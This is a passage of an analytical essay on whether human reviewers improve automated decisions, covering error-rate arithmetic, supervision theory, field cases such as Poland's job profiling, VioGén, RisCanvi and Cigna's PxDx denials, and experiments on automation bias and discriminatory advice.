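| 1% | 20 | 99 | 1.19% | 1.79% |

At an error rate of 5%, she changes nearly 200 decisions and leaves only five fewer errors than before. With the most accurate system, she adds more errors than she removes. She is no more careless than before, but she has more correct decisions to spoil. A reviewer reduces errors only if she is more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one when 5% of decisions are wrong, and more than 99 times as likely when 1% are wrong.

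We can't tell from the override rate which of these reviewers we have. If 5% of decisions are wrong and a reviewer changes 2% of all decisions, the final error rate could be anywhere from 3%, if every change was a correction, to 7%, if every change was a mistake.

Corrections are only some of the changes a reviewer makes, so the share of errors she corrects (d) can't exceed the override rate divided by the error rate (e). If the Polish profiling program was wrong in 5% of cases, counsellors who changed 0.58% of profiles corrected at most 12% of its errors that way. If it was wrong in 0.5% of cases, they could have corrected every error. A low override rate is therefore damning only if we know from other evidence, perhaps a careful re-examination of a sample of cases, that the original decisions were often wrong.

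### Why a sensible superior stops checking

How many errors a reviewer catches depends partly on how hard she looks, which Aghion and Tirole treat as a choice. In their model, E and e are again the superior's and the subordinate's chances of learning the facts, so e is no longer an error rate. The superior gets B from her favourite project and αB on average from the subordinate's favourite. The subordinate gets b from his own favourite and βb on average from hers. The functions gP and gA give the disutility of effort for the superior and the subordinate respectively.

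- Superior's payoff: EB + (1 − E)eαB − gP(E)
- Subordinate's payoff: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − gA(e)

The benefit of checking is (1 − αe)B, the difference between the B she gets if she learns the facts and the αeB she can expect if she doesn't. She should check more until the marginal cost of her effort, gP′(E), equals this benefit.

The benefit shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed (a higher e) or as his aims move closer to hers (a higher α). It is 0.6B when e = 0.8 and α = 0.5, but 0.145B, about a quarter as much, when e = 0.95 and α = 0.9. A superior with an able and loyal subordinate will therefore check very little, with good reason, but she is also unlikely to notice the occasional proposal that suits only him. The model assumes that she knows how able and loyal he is. A superior who overrates either quality will check too little even by her own standards.

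Time pressure has a similar effect. When a decision is urgent, checking delays the project's earnings, so a superior whose aims are close enough to her subordinate's does best to approve the project without checking it. When several superiors share the profit as partners, each receives only part of what her checking gains and may leave the work to the others. Aghion and Tirole find that total checking can therefore fall as partners are added, though it can also rise if a little checking is easy for each partner and a lot is very hard.

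Close checking can also discourage the subordinate. His findings affect the choice only when the superior hasn't learned the facts herself, so his benefit from working harder is (1 − E)b. If she learns them 60% of the time instead of 10%, that benefit drops from 0.9b to 0.4b. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm should give its managers more subordinates than they can properly supervise, because an overloaded manager can't interfere much even if she wants to.

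That conclusion applies to work that involves searching for a good option. Where everybody knows in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement or tax evasion, Aghion and Tirole accept that more checking makes people behave better. Expense claims belong in this group. A computer program doesn't get discouraged, so the case for reviewing its decisions lightly must depend on what checking costs and how much it finds.

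The model gives two more reasons for caution about override rates. First, subordinates may hold back proposals they expect the superior to refuse. Aghion and Tirole say that anyone counting how often she overrules them has to correct for this; otherwise, a judge known to be strict could appear more lenient than her colleagues. Second, a superior may knowingly approve a proposal that isn't the best one because she wants a reputation for intervening only when it matters. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, but both are recorded simply as approvals.

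### Questions without a right answer

All the calculations about accuracy assume that a correct decision exists. There is a correct answer to whether the defendant fired the gun, but there may be none to whether he should serve fourteen months or eighteen. If there is none, it makes no sense to say that the professional is right 95% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers such doubts by arguing that a standard shared by a society would be enough for jury theorems to apply, provided it exists before the group starts deciding. For sentencing, lay judges may be as good a source of that standard as lawyers.

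People may also have a right to take part in decisions whether or not they improve them. Jury theorems leave this out by design. In an argument about democracy that the encyclopedia describes, Estlund accepts that some citizens are more competent than others but denies that anyone can identify them beyond reasonable doubt. Those excluded could then rightly object to being ruled by the rest. The argument is weaker in a courtroom, where it is obvious who has studied law. It still has some force on questions that legal training doesn't settle, such as whether a witness is honest or a punishment is fair.

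Hardwig's case for deference covers only matters within the expert's expertise. A lay judge can accept the professional's account of which sentences the law allows and still insist on her own view of which one the defendant deserves. The administrative lay judges in Machura's review seem to divide questions in much the same way.

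## How often do human reviewers change automated decisions?

Whether a reviewer improves an automated system's decisions depends on how often she changes them and how often they were wrong. For systems in daily use, researchers and journalists have sometimes found how often reviewers change decisions, or a substitute such as the time spent on each case, but they have hardly ever found how often the system was wrong.

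### Scores that officials rarely change

Polish job counsellors changed 0.58% of the profiles their software calculated, or about one in 170. The extra typing and the fear of scrutiny explain this low figure better than trust in the program does. AlgorithmWatch reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work and 80% thought the system should be changed. People don't usually defer to a program they consider useless. However, the evaluation counted job centres rather than counsellors, so managers may have given these answers.

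GISWatch, a publication on technology and human rights, reports that the program gave each answer between 0 and 8 points and calculated the profile from these points. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, 2% of the unemployed were in the first profile and 65% in the second. Single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely than others to be assigned to the third, which offered hardly any help.

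Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the profiling system in the Constitutional Court, mainly arguing that parliament should have specified in the act itself which data the program could use. The challenge had little to do with human review. The government decided to scrap the system, and job centres stopped using it in 2019. Nobody seems to have re-examined a sample of profiles to find out how many were wrong.

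Police in Spain use a program called VioGén to estimate the danger to women who report gender violence. Officers can raise a score if they think the danger is greater, but they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases, according to a 2014 study cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020*. Officers decide on protection according to the risk level. At the lowest levels they discreetly check on the woman from time to time, and at the highest they may give her an alarm button, track the aggressor or guard her home.

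The same 95% figure appears in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, a report on an audit by Eticas, an organisation that examines algorithms. A text in the AI Incident Database, apparently from the same audit, adds that officers raise scores less often when they feel overworked. If Eticas took the figure from the 2014 study, all these reports rely on a single measurement that is more than ten years old.

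An override rate of 5% is almost nine times the Polish rate, and it may be high enough if the formula seldom underrates the danger. The effect of workload is more worrying, because a higher score usually means more work for the police. An overworked officer therefore has a reason not to raise the score that is unrelated to the danger to the woman.

Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has been in charge of VioGén since its early stages, told AlgorithmWatch that the formula was a "simple algorithm". It gives more weight to the factors that research has linked most closely to repeat offending, but he declined to disclose the details. Eticas says it offered the Spanish ministry a free, confidential audit several times from 2018, and that the ministry liked the idea but took no action. So in 2021 Eticas began reconstructing the system's behaviour from outside, with the help of the Ana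 Bella Foundation.

Of the women the auditors interviewed, 80% reported problems with VioGén and 35% knew their risk score. The auditors acknowledge that the sample wasn't representative. But a woman may know things about the man that the form doesn't cover, and if she doesn't know her score, she can't tell the officer that it is too low. *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, a New York Times story published in The Star in August 2024, reported that the government had still not released comprehensive data on how well VioGén worked and had refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm.

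RisCanvi, which Catalan prisons use to estimate the risk that prisoners will reoffend, seems to have no published override rate. According to Euronews (2024), the program scores each prisoner on 43 risk factors, and its conclusions go into the report a judge typically receives when the prisoner applies for parole. As of 2022, it directly affected the cases of about 7,713 people. The professionals who make the decision don't have to agree with the program. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* says only that their evaluation seems to match its result in the great majority of cases.

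Castillo Ocaranza, who has researched the tool, considers it about as accurate as human experts, so experts could often agree with it without deferring to it. But he also finds that it tends to be more lenient than they are. If experts are stricter when they judge alone, they should sometimes consider a prisoner more dangerous than the tool does, unless seeing its result changes their minds.

RisCanvi is unusual in having at least a partial figure for its errors. Eticas' *RisCanvi, an algorithm to predict whether a prisoner will commit a violent* describes an official study that included 410 prisoners who got temporary release in 2010 after at least one full evaluation. Of those the program had rated a high or medium risk for violence, 42.7% did not reoffend on release. This figure may overstate the rate of false alarms, because a medium-risk rating isn't a prediction that someone will reoffend.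 Officials had also chosen these prisoners for release, so they may have been safer than others with the same rating. To judge the program, we would also need to know how many of the prisoners it rated low-risk went on to reoffend.

The Catalan government planned to update the algorithm in 2025. According to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025), 7,302 prisoners were involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022, and 5,785 of them had no valid assessment at the time, either because staff hadn't done one yet or because it had passed its six-month limit. Staff had no current score to override in those cases, so even a complete record of overrides would not include them.

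*El Estado algorítmico*, a Spanish legal study of both systems, argues that the kind of human oversight the EU's AI Act requires doesn't work in practice. It relies on legal sources, technical assessments and institutional documents, so it doesn't add a new count of how often officials intervened.

### Denials signed in batches

The main evidence about reviews at Cigna, an American health insurer, is how long they take. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's process, called PxDx (for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), compares the test or treatment on a claim with a list of the conditions for which the company considers it appropriate. Cigna can pay automatically if the patient's diagnosis is on the list. Otherwise, the claim goes to one of the company's doctors, known as medical directors, to sign the denial.

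In March 2023 the investigative news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims that an automated system had flagged over two months in 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total, according to internal Cigna documents and interviews with former staff. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would be about 40 hours' work at that average speed.

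Former employees said that the doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50. The 1.2 seconds per claim may therefore be an average over whole batches, and a doctor may have looked at a particular claim for less than a second, if at all. The documents don't show how often doctors refused to sign, so we can't calculate an override rate from them.

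Cigna disputes much of this. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which the company and the patients suing it each summarise their case, Cigna says the doctors had the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information to review, and could approve the denial if they agreed with it. Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but doesn't offer another one in the filing.

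Its argument has some merit. If a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses, a doctor may not need the patient's file to see that the diagnosis on the claim isn't one of them. But in that case the doctor adds very little to the software's check, and a diagnosis code can leave out the reason for a test.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had bone pain, and a $350 blood test confirmed his own doctor's suspicion that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test wasn't "medically necessary", and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. An independent reviewer who read the medical record overturned the decision seven months after the test. The case shows how a reviewer can repeat an error by applying the same rule as the software, though it is only one case, and ProPublica, which reported it, presumably chose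 it because it was striking.

Former executives said that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse screened the claim and a doctor reviewed it, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was cheaper to pay many small claims than to examine them. PxDx made denying them worthwhile only because the doctors didn't open the files. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that this would cause more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs. It added the test, and separately estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

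Cigna told ProPublica that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and that nobody is denied care, because the review happens after treatment. It later added that most patients pay nothing extra even if a claim is denied, and that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm". In *Cigna's Answer to Plaintiffs' Third Amended Complaint* (2025), the company again denied that an algorithm powers PxDx, but admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

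Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claim for benefits, and removed three of the six plaintiffs after Cigna produced evidence that it hadn't used PxDx to deny their insurance claims. He let the other three continue to sue for breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to run a health plan in its members' interests, and let some of them also continue under California's unfair competition law.

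The health plans in a lawsuit against Cigna promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The judge rejected Cigna's reading, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). The judge was deciding whether the patients had alleged enough for the case to continue, not whether their account of the reviews was true.

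The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) states that by August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and that lawyers in the California case were questioning witnesses jointly with lawyers in a similar Connecticut case. It also records that another plaintiff left the California case that month, leaving two of the original six. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that on 30 October, in what appears to be the same case, a group of Cigna members asked a California federal court to approve a class of 3 million people. The parties' proposed timetable gives Cigna until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request, so a ruling on whether its doctors reviewed claims properly is still some way off.

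### Real review for some applicants only

An average can also hide large differences between the cases a single reviewer handles. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, found this when it looked at how employers use automated recruitment tools. These tools use written applications or skills tests to score how well each candidate fits the job. Most employers told the ICO that the scores only supported human decisions, because hiring managers had to review them and select candidates by hand.

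The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes an employer whose tool rates every candidate red, amber or green. The hiring manager can see each candidate's rating and answers, and she has been trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the green candidates. She may review some of the amber ones, but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that she rubber-stamps the red candidates' rejections, which therefore legally count as decisions taken solely by a machine.

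Suppose a hiring manager has the information and authority to review all 1,000 applicants, and a tool rates 150 of them green, 250 amber and 600 red. She reads the green applications carefully and turns down 100, finds 20 good candidates among the amber ones, and rejects all the red ones after a glance. If green means "interview" and the other colours mean "reject", she has departed from the tool's advice in 12% of cases, about twenty times the Polish rate, but 600 applicants have had no real review.

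This may be sensible for the employer. If there are enough good candidates among the green ones, reading 600 more applications takes time and may not lead to a better hire. But an applicant the tool wrongly rated red gains nothing when the manager carefully reads someone else's answers. The manager is also unlikely to discover the mistake, because she interviews the weak candidates the tool overrated but never meets the strong ones it underrated.

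By contrast, the ICO regards human involvement as meaningful when a recruiter goes through every candidate's score, profile and answers, can also consult CVs, and then decides whether to progress or reject each person. It doesn't count helping to design the tool or choosing what it should reward as human involvement, because that work was done long before anyone applied.

The ICO says it "frequently saw evidence" that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates, and that employers couldn't consistently show how they had guarded against this. Its findings don't include a count of how many candidates were rejected without human review. It also cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely. If that is typical, many applicants are rejected without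 anyone looking at their applications.

### Reviewers who often disagree with the score

American judges show much less deference when they decide whether to release defendants before trial. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied more than a million criminal cases in Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider risk scores when making bail decisions. Judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. More defendants also missed court dates or committed crimes before trial.

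Overriding an algorithm helps only if judges do it in the right cases. This is hard to check, because nobody knows whether a defendant kept in jail would have come back to court. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) develops a way to estimate these missing outcomes. It finds that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and were more likely to use relevant information it lacked and less likely to overreact to striking events.

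These results make it hard to treat a high override rate as a sign of good oversight. Always following the algorithm would have made decisions by the 90% more accurate and decisions by the other 10% less accurate.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child abuse and neglect seem to have used their discretion better. They see a risk score and decide whether the county should investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some of the scores it displayed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the incorrect scores than the correct ones, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

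The reviewers' behaviour depended on whether the score had been calculated correctly, which is stronger evidence of real review than any override rate. It also weakens the idea that people will always follow a machine if disagreeing takes extra effort. But staff missed some of the faulty scores, and even those who notice a miscalculation may not notice when a correctly calculated score is a poor prediction for a particular child.

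The screeners could also compare the score with the allegation itself. Polish counsellors had independent information too, because they met the unemployed person, but they seldom used it to change a profile. Independent information therefore seems to help, but not to be enough. The two offices differ in too many other ways to determine from these cases alone what made the difference.

### What the figures leave out

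| Case | What the reviewer could do | How often or how fast | What is known about errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | Change the profile, with a written reason | 0.58% changed | No error rate found |
| VioGén, Spain | Raise the risk score | About 5% changed, in a 2014 study | No comprehensive official data |
| RisCanvi, Catalonia | Disagree with the risk rating | Mostly matched, with no percentage | 42.7% of those rated medium or high risk did not reoffend, in a small sample |
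| Cigna's PxDx, US | Refuse to sign a denial | 1.2 seconds on average, disputed by Cigna | No error rate found |
| UK recruitment tools | Read the answers and change the outcome | Low scorers often passed over, with no count | Wrongly rejected candidates rarely come to light |
| US bail decisions | Depart from the algorithm's recommendation | Frequent overrides | 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when overriding it |
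| Allegheny County, US | Depart from the score, sometimes with a supervisor's approval | Less likely to follow miscalculated scores | Researchers could identify the miscalculated scores |

Few operators publish how often their staff override a system, and even a published rate may reflect the employer's rules more than the reviewers' judgment. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in an advocacy newsletter, describes nH Predict, a tool that estimates how many days of care a patient should need after an illness or injury. Internal documents reportedly set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's projections, and staff who missed it risked discipline. If so, the employer had largely determined how often staff would disagree with the tool before they saw any patients.

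Error rates are even scarcer, and appeals are a poor substitute. A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary built nH Predict, alleges that patients who appealed its denials won about 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The 90% figure isn't a reliable error rate, though some people have reported it as an error rate, because patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't and may supply new information that the first reviewer never had.

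Appeals can establish little about how many refusals are mistaken. In 2023, insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US health programme for older people, refused 3.2 million requests for treatment. Patients appealed against about 12% of the refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals, so at least about 10% of all refusals were overturned and only about 2% were upheld. The other 88% were not appealed. If we count every overturned refusal as a mistake and every upheld one as correct, the share of mistaken refusals could be anywhere between about 10% and 98%. These figures also include refusals in which no algorithm played a part.

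An operator could narrow that range by having someone re-examine a random sample of decisions, including those nobody appealed. This would work for insurance claims, where the medical records usually still exist. It would be harder in recruitment, because an employer can reread a rejected application but can't find out how well the applicant would have done the job.

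## Can people catch a machine's errors in controlled experiments?

Field records rarely show which of the original decisions were wrong. In an experiment, researchers know which outputs are wrong, often because they planted the errors. They can count how many errors a reviewer catches and how many correct outputs she wrongly changes, to work out whether she does more good than harm. If she gives her own answer before seeing the machine's, they can also count how often a wrong output makes her abandon a correct answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, describes this count as a way to measure automation bias.

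### Doctors and a failing program

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify heartbeat recordings as normal or abnormal. Only 11 were experienced doctors, while 19 were residents, who still practise under supervision, and 18 were final-year medical students, though the researchers call the participants physicians.

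Each participant classified 40 recordings, half of them abnormal, with recommendations from what appeared to be a single AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in testing, but they had edited the recommendations by hand so that nine of the first ten were right, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten recordings, they also showed a picture of a different heartbeat from the one playing, as an extra hint that something had gone wrong.

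In the first block of ten, participants got 81% right, less than they would have by accepting every recommendation. They must therefore have rejected at least 9.5% of the correct recommendations, or about 21% if they caught all the wrong ones. In the next two blocks they did better than the program but worse than people working without it. By the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, their accuracy had fallen to 58%, so they still accepted 42% of the recommendations.

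Tiredness probably doesn't explain the decline. Half the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the recommendation, and the accuracy of these first answers didn't fall significantly from block to block, even when the sound and picture didn't match. With 24 people in that group, the trial could have missed a small decline, but the recommendations seem to have caused most of the decline.

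Schlicker and colleagues expected judging first to protect people from bad advice, but in the last block, those who judged first got 52% of their final answers right, against 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. The groups are too small to establish that judging first does harm, but the result shows that having an answer of one's own isn't enough to protect people. In that block, the program agreed with every mistaken first answer and contradicted every correct one, so anyone who switched to its answer gave up a correct one.

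Participants may have doubted themselves more than the program. In the judge-first group, confidence in the first answer fell sooner than trust in the program, although those answers were no less accurate than before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the program's advertised accuracy of 96% made people question their own judgment. At first that would have been reasonable. Someone who is right 80% of the time should expect to disagree with a 96% accurate program in about 22% of cases, and should usually defer to it in those cases. But if the program is always wrong, she will disagree with it in 80% of cases, which should make her doubt that it is 96% accurate.

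Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the program had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed. A doctor who overrides a bad recommendation protects that patient, but she won't warn anyone else if she doesn't realise the program is failing.

### Errors that take knowledge to see

How many errors people catch also depends on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people recruited online to check greenhouse gas figures, each presented as "according to the AI", against tables from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors like those that language models had made in earlier work. Each participant saw ten tables. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those came with a wrong figure.

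Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for which figures count. One table had a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with the two ways of accounting for emissions from purchased energy, and 21% of participants accepted it. The reviewers' measured accuracy therefore depended heavily on which errors the researchers chose.

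About half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, much as Polish job counsellors had to justify each change of profile. They rejected fewer wrong figures than the other participants, but also fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and a fuller statistical analysis found no difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence that people correct fewer AI errors when correcting takes effort. The experiment does show this, but the extra effort did not make the final answers worse overall.

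People who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it, mainly because they missed fewer errors. However, the experiment was likely to favour sceptics, since rejecting every figure would have earned a score of 57% and accepting every figure 43%. If only one figure in twenty had been wrong, the sceptics' readiness to reject correct figures would have lowered their scores more.

Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on correct ones, so a supervisor could not have used the time they took to predict which errors they would miss. A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of participants made no consistent difference. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been trying their best, or that the bonus may have been too small or too hard to win.

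Errors are harder to define when the task is a matter of opinion. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators, in which people who saw a language model's suggestions chose labels closer to the model's. They weren't any faster, but they felt more confident. The model also looked much more accurate when the researchers graded it against these labels than against labels from people who saw no suggestions. An organisation that uses its reviewers' decisions to measure a system's error rate could underestimate that rate for the same reason.

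### Frequent changes that don't help

Reviewers can intervene often and still make decisions worse. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, ran an experiment in 2021 with 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students. Participants predicted how American high school students had ranked in a national maths test, using nine facts about each student, such as family background and favourite subject. They chose whether to get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person, knowing both were equally accurate on average.

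For some participants, the estimate they received automatically became their prediction. These participants chose the model 66% of the time. The others could adjust the estimate before submitting it, and they chose the model 7 percentage points more often. They were also more confident in their predictions (48 out of 100, compared with 41), but slightly less accurate, missing the true rank by an average of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4.

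Participants changed 63% of the estimates, so they weren't rubber-stamping them, but they changed the wrong ones or moved them in the wrong direction. Sele and Chugunova classed the worst quarter of estimates, those at least 26 percentiles off, as large errors. Participants adjusted 60% of these, compared with 64% of the others, and when they did adjust a large error, they moved it by less. They also made smaller adjustments to the model's estimates than to a person's, though the two sets of estimates were almost identical.

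The participants' failure to spot the large errors isn't surprising, because they had only the nine facts the model had already used and nobody told them how earlier predictions had turned out. From those facts alone, they couldn't tell which students would do far better than the facts suggested. The experiment is a fair test of reviewers who have only the program's information, but it is weaker evidence about reviewers who can interview the student. Letting people keep control also reduced accuracy by 0.6 percentiles. That loss might be acceptable if people would otherwise refuse to use a good model, but here most chose the model even when they couldn't adjust it.

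### Discriminatory recommendations

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether overseers correct an unfair system. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy, who each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either alone or with one of two programs. The "fair" program ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" one used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which program they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

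The applicants were real people who had taken part in an earlier stage. Job applicants had added up numbers for five minutes, and loan applicants had decided how much of a small sum to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well, and most would have earned more by always following the program.

Participants didn't follow the program closely. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair program than the discriminatory one. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a program's advice, rather than automation bias.

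But the discriminatory program still influenced whom they chose:

| Help from | Effect of gender on choices | Effect of nationality on choices |
|---|---|---|
| No program | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair program | No clear preference | Bias not reduced |
| Generic program | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

These results are compatible because a program can change who gets hired without controlling any single decision, by slightly influencing thousands of decisions in the same direction. An auditor who saw how often these professionals ignored the program might conclude that they were exercising independent judgment, and wouldn't notice that as a group they had switched from favouring women to favouring men.

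The generic program was more accurate than the fair one, at about 91% to 92% against 85%, although the researchers didn't check this on a separate set of applicants. A professional who wanted the best performer had some reason to follow the generic program, so discrimination here isn't an error in quite the same sense as a misread heartbeat. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the researchers found that people put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and that they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the program.

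Norton (2026), in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, gives a much higher figure for adherence. If it comes from a University of Washington experiment described in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, the design may explain part of the gap. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so following the program was an easy way to settle a tie. A participant looking at one vacancy had no mistake to find, although following the program over many vacancies would still produce discrimination.

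A study of parole decisions looks more encouraging. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 people without legal expertise to grant or deny parole to fictional prisoners. They took criminal histories from a real American data set and assigned each one to both men and women from two ethnic groups, so differences in criminal record could not justify treating the groups differently. Every participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a picture of how biased the AI was.

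With these pictures, participants showed less bias by sex and ethnicity than when they decided alone. But the pictures made decisions only marginally fairer than the recommendations alone did, so most of the gain may have come from the recommendations, which the researchers had balanced between the groups. The study suggests that balanced advice can make people fairer. But because the researchers generated the bias figures at random, it can't show whether people would catch a program that really discriminated.

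### Following advice that fits

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for automation bias by giving participants a prediction of a teacher's performance along with other evidence that contradicted it. Participants were no more inclined to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. A second experiment confirmed this and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice when it fits what they already believe about a group.

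Police officers also seem to be selective. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch officers a mock predictive policing system and found that they trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Adding an explanation did not affect their trust.

An officer who rejects a recommendation that contradicts what he knows may be catching an error, so preferring advice that confirms one's own view isn't necessarily a fault. It becomes a fault if his view rests on a stereotype, because the advice then gives him an apparently objective reason to act on that stereotype. The experiment doesn't show which is more common, since Selten and colleagues studied whether advice matched the officers' intuition, not whether that intuition was sound.

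The later European experiment only partly supports the idea. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals overrode the fair program in favour of applicants they preferred. However, participants' stated preferences affected their choices about equally whether they had the fair program, the discriminatory one or none. If people had used the programs mainly as an excuse, their preferences should have mattered more when a program supported them. The professionals seem to have arrived with prejudices that neither program strengthened or weakened.

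### Novices and experts

Many experiments use people who have never done the job, which matters because novices and experts can react to the same output in opposite ways. In Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, nearly 800 people, from laypeople to family doctors, used an AI tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning in plain language. The explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong, but doctors didn't follow this pattern.

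If those figures are percentage points, the explanations would help laypeople on average as long as the AI was wrong in fewer than about 38% of cases. That may be good enough for someone deciding whether to see a doctor. But it makes laypeople poor reviewers, because the explanations do the most harm when the AI is wrong, and those are the cases a reviewer is supposed to catch.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) finds a similar divide among published experiments. Five of the experiments that found automation bias gave online workers tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three that gave experts tasks like those in their own work found much weaker evidence of bias, and all four that found no evidence of it also used experts in this way. The survey suggests that much of the bias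 in earlier work came from people who had no reason to check the machine. However, most of the studies that found bias also asked people to predict the future, so task difficulty may explain some of the difference.

Training may help even before people have much experience. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy a target identification task. The cadets first made their own identification, then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They handled the advice better than 702 comparable members of the public from nine countries in an earlier run of the same experiment. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' education may explain this, but acknowledge they can't prove it. People who choose a military academy probably differ from others in ways besides their training.

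Medical expertise doesn't reliably protect people from bad advice. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. According to *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, a post about that study, the physicians couldn't filter out the bad advice effectively. Schlicker and colleagues (2026) found much the same with heart sounds, and professional experience made no difference to their results.

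One possible reason is that those participants were experts in medicine but not in classifying recorded heartbeats. Few were cardiologists, only a sixth had ever used digital recordings of this kind, and on average they rated their own skill at listening to hearts 3 out of 5. Skill at the particular task, rather than profession, may help a reviewer catch a machine's errors. However, a trial with so few experienced doctors could easily miss a benefit of experience.

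### From the laboratory to the office

Experimenters need many errors to get results from a short session, but systems in daily use may make few. A reviewer who correctly judges two thirds of both the right and the wrong outputs would raise accuracy from 43% to 67% in the greenhouse gas experiment. If one output in twenty were wrong, the same reviewer would lower accuracy from 95% to 67%. She would probably reject fewer outputs from a system she knew to be good, but she would then also catch fewer of its errors.

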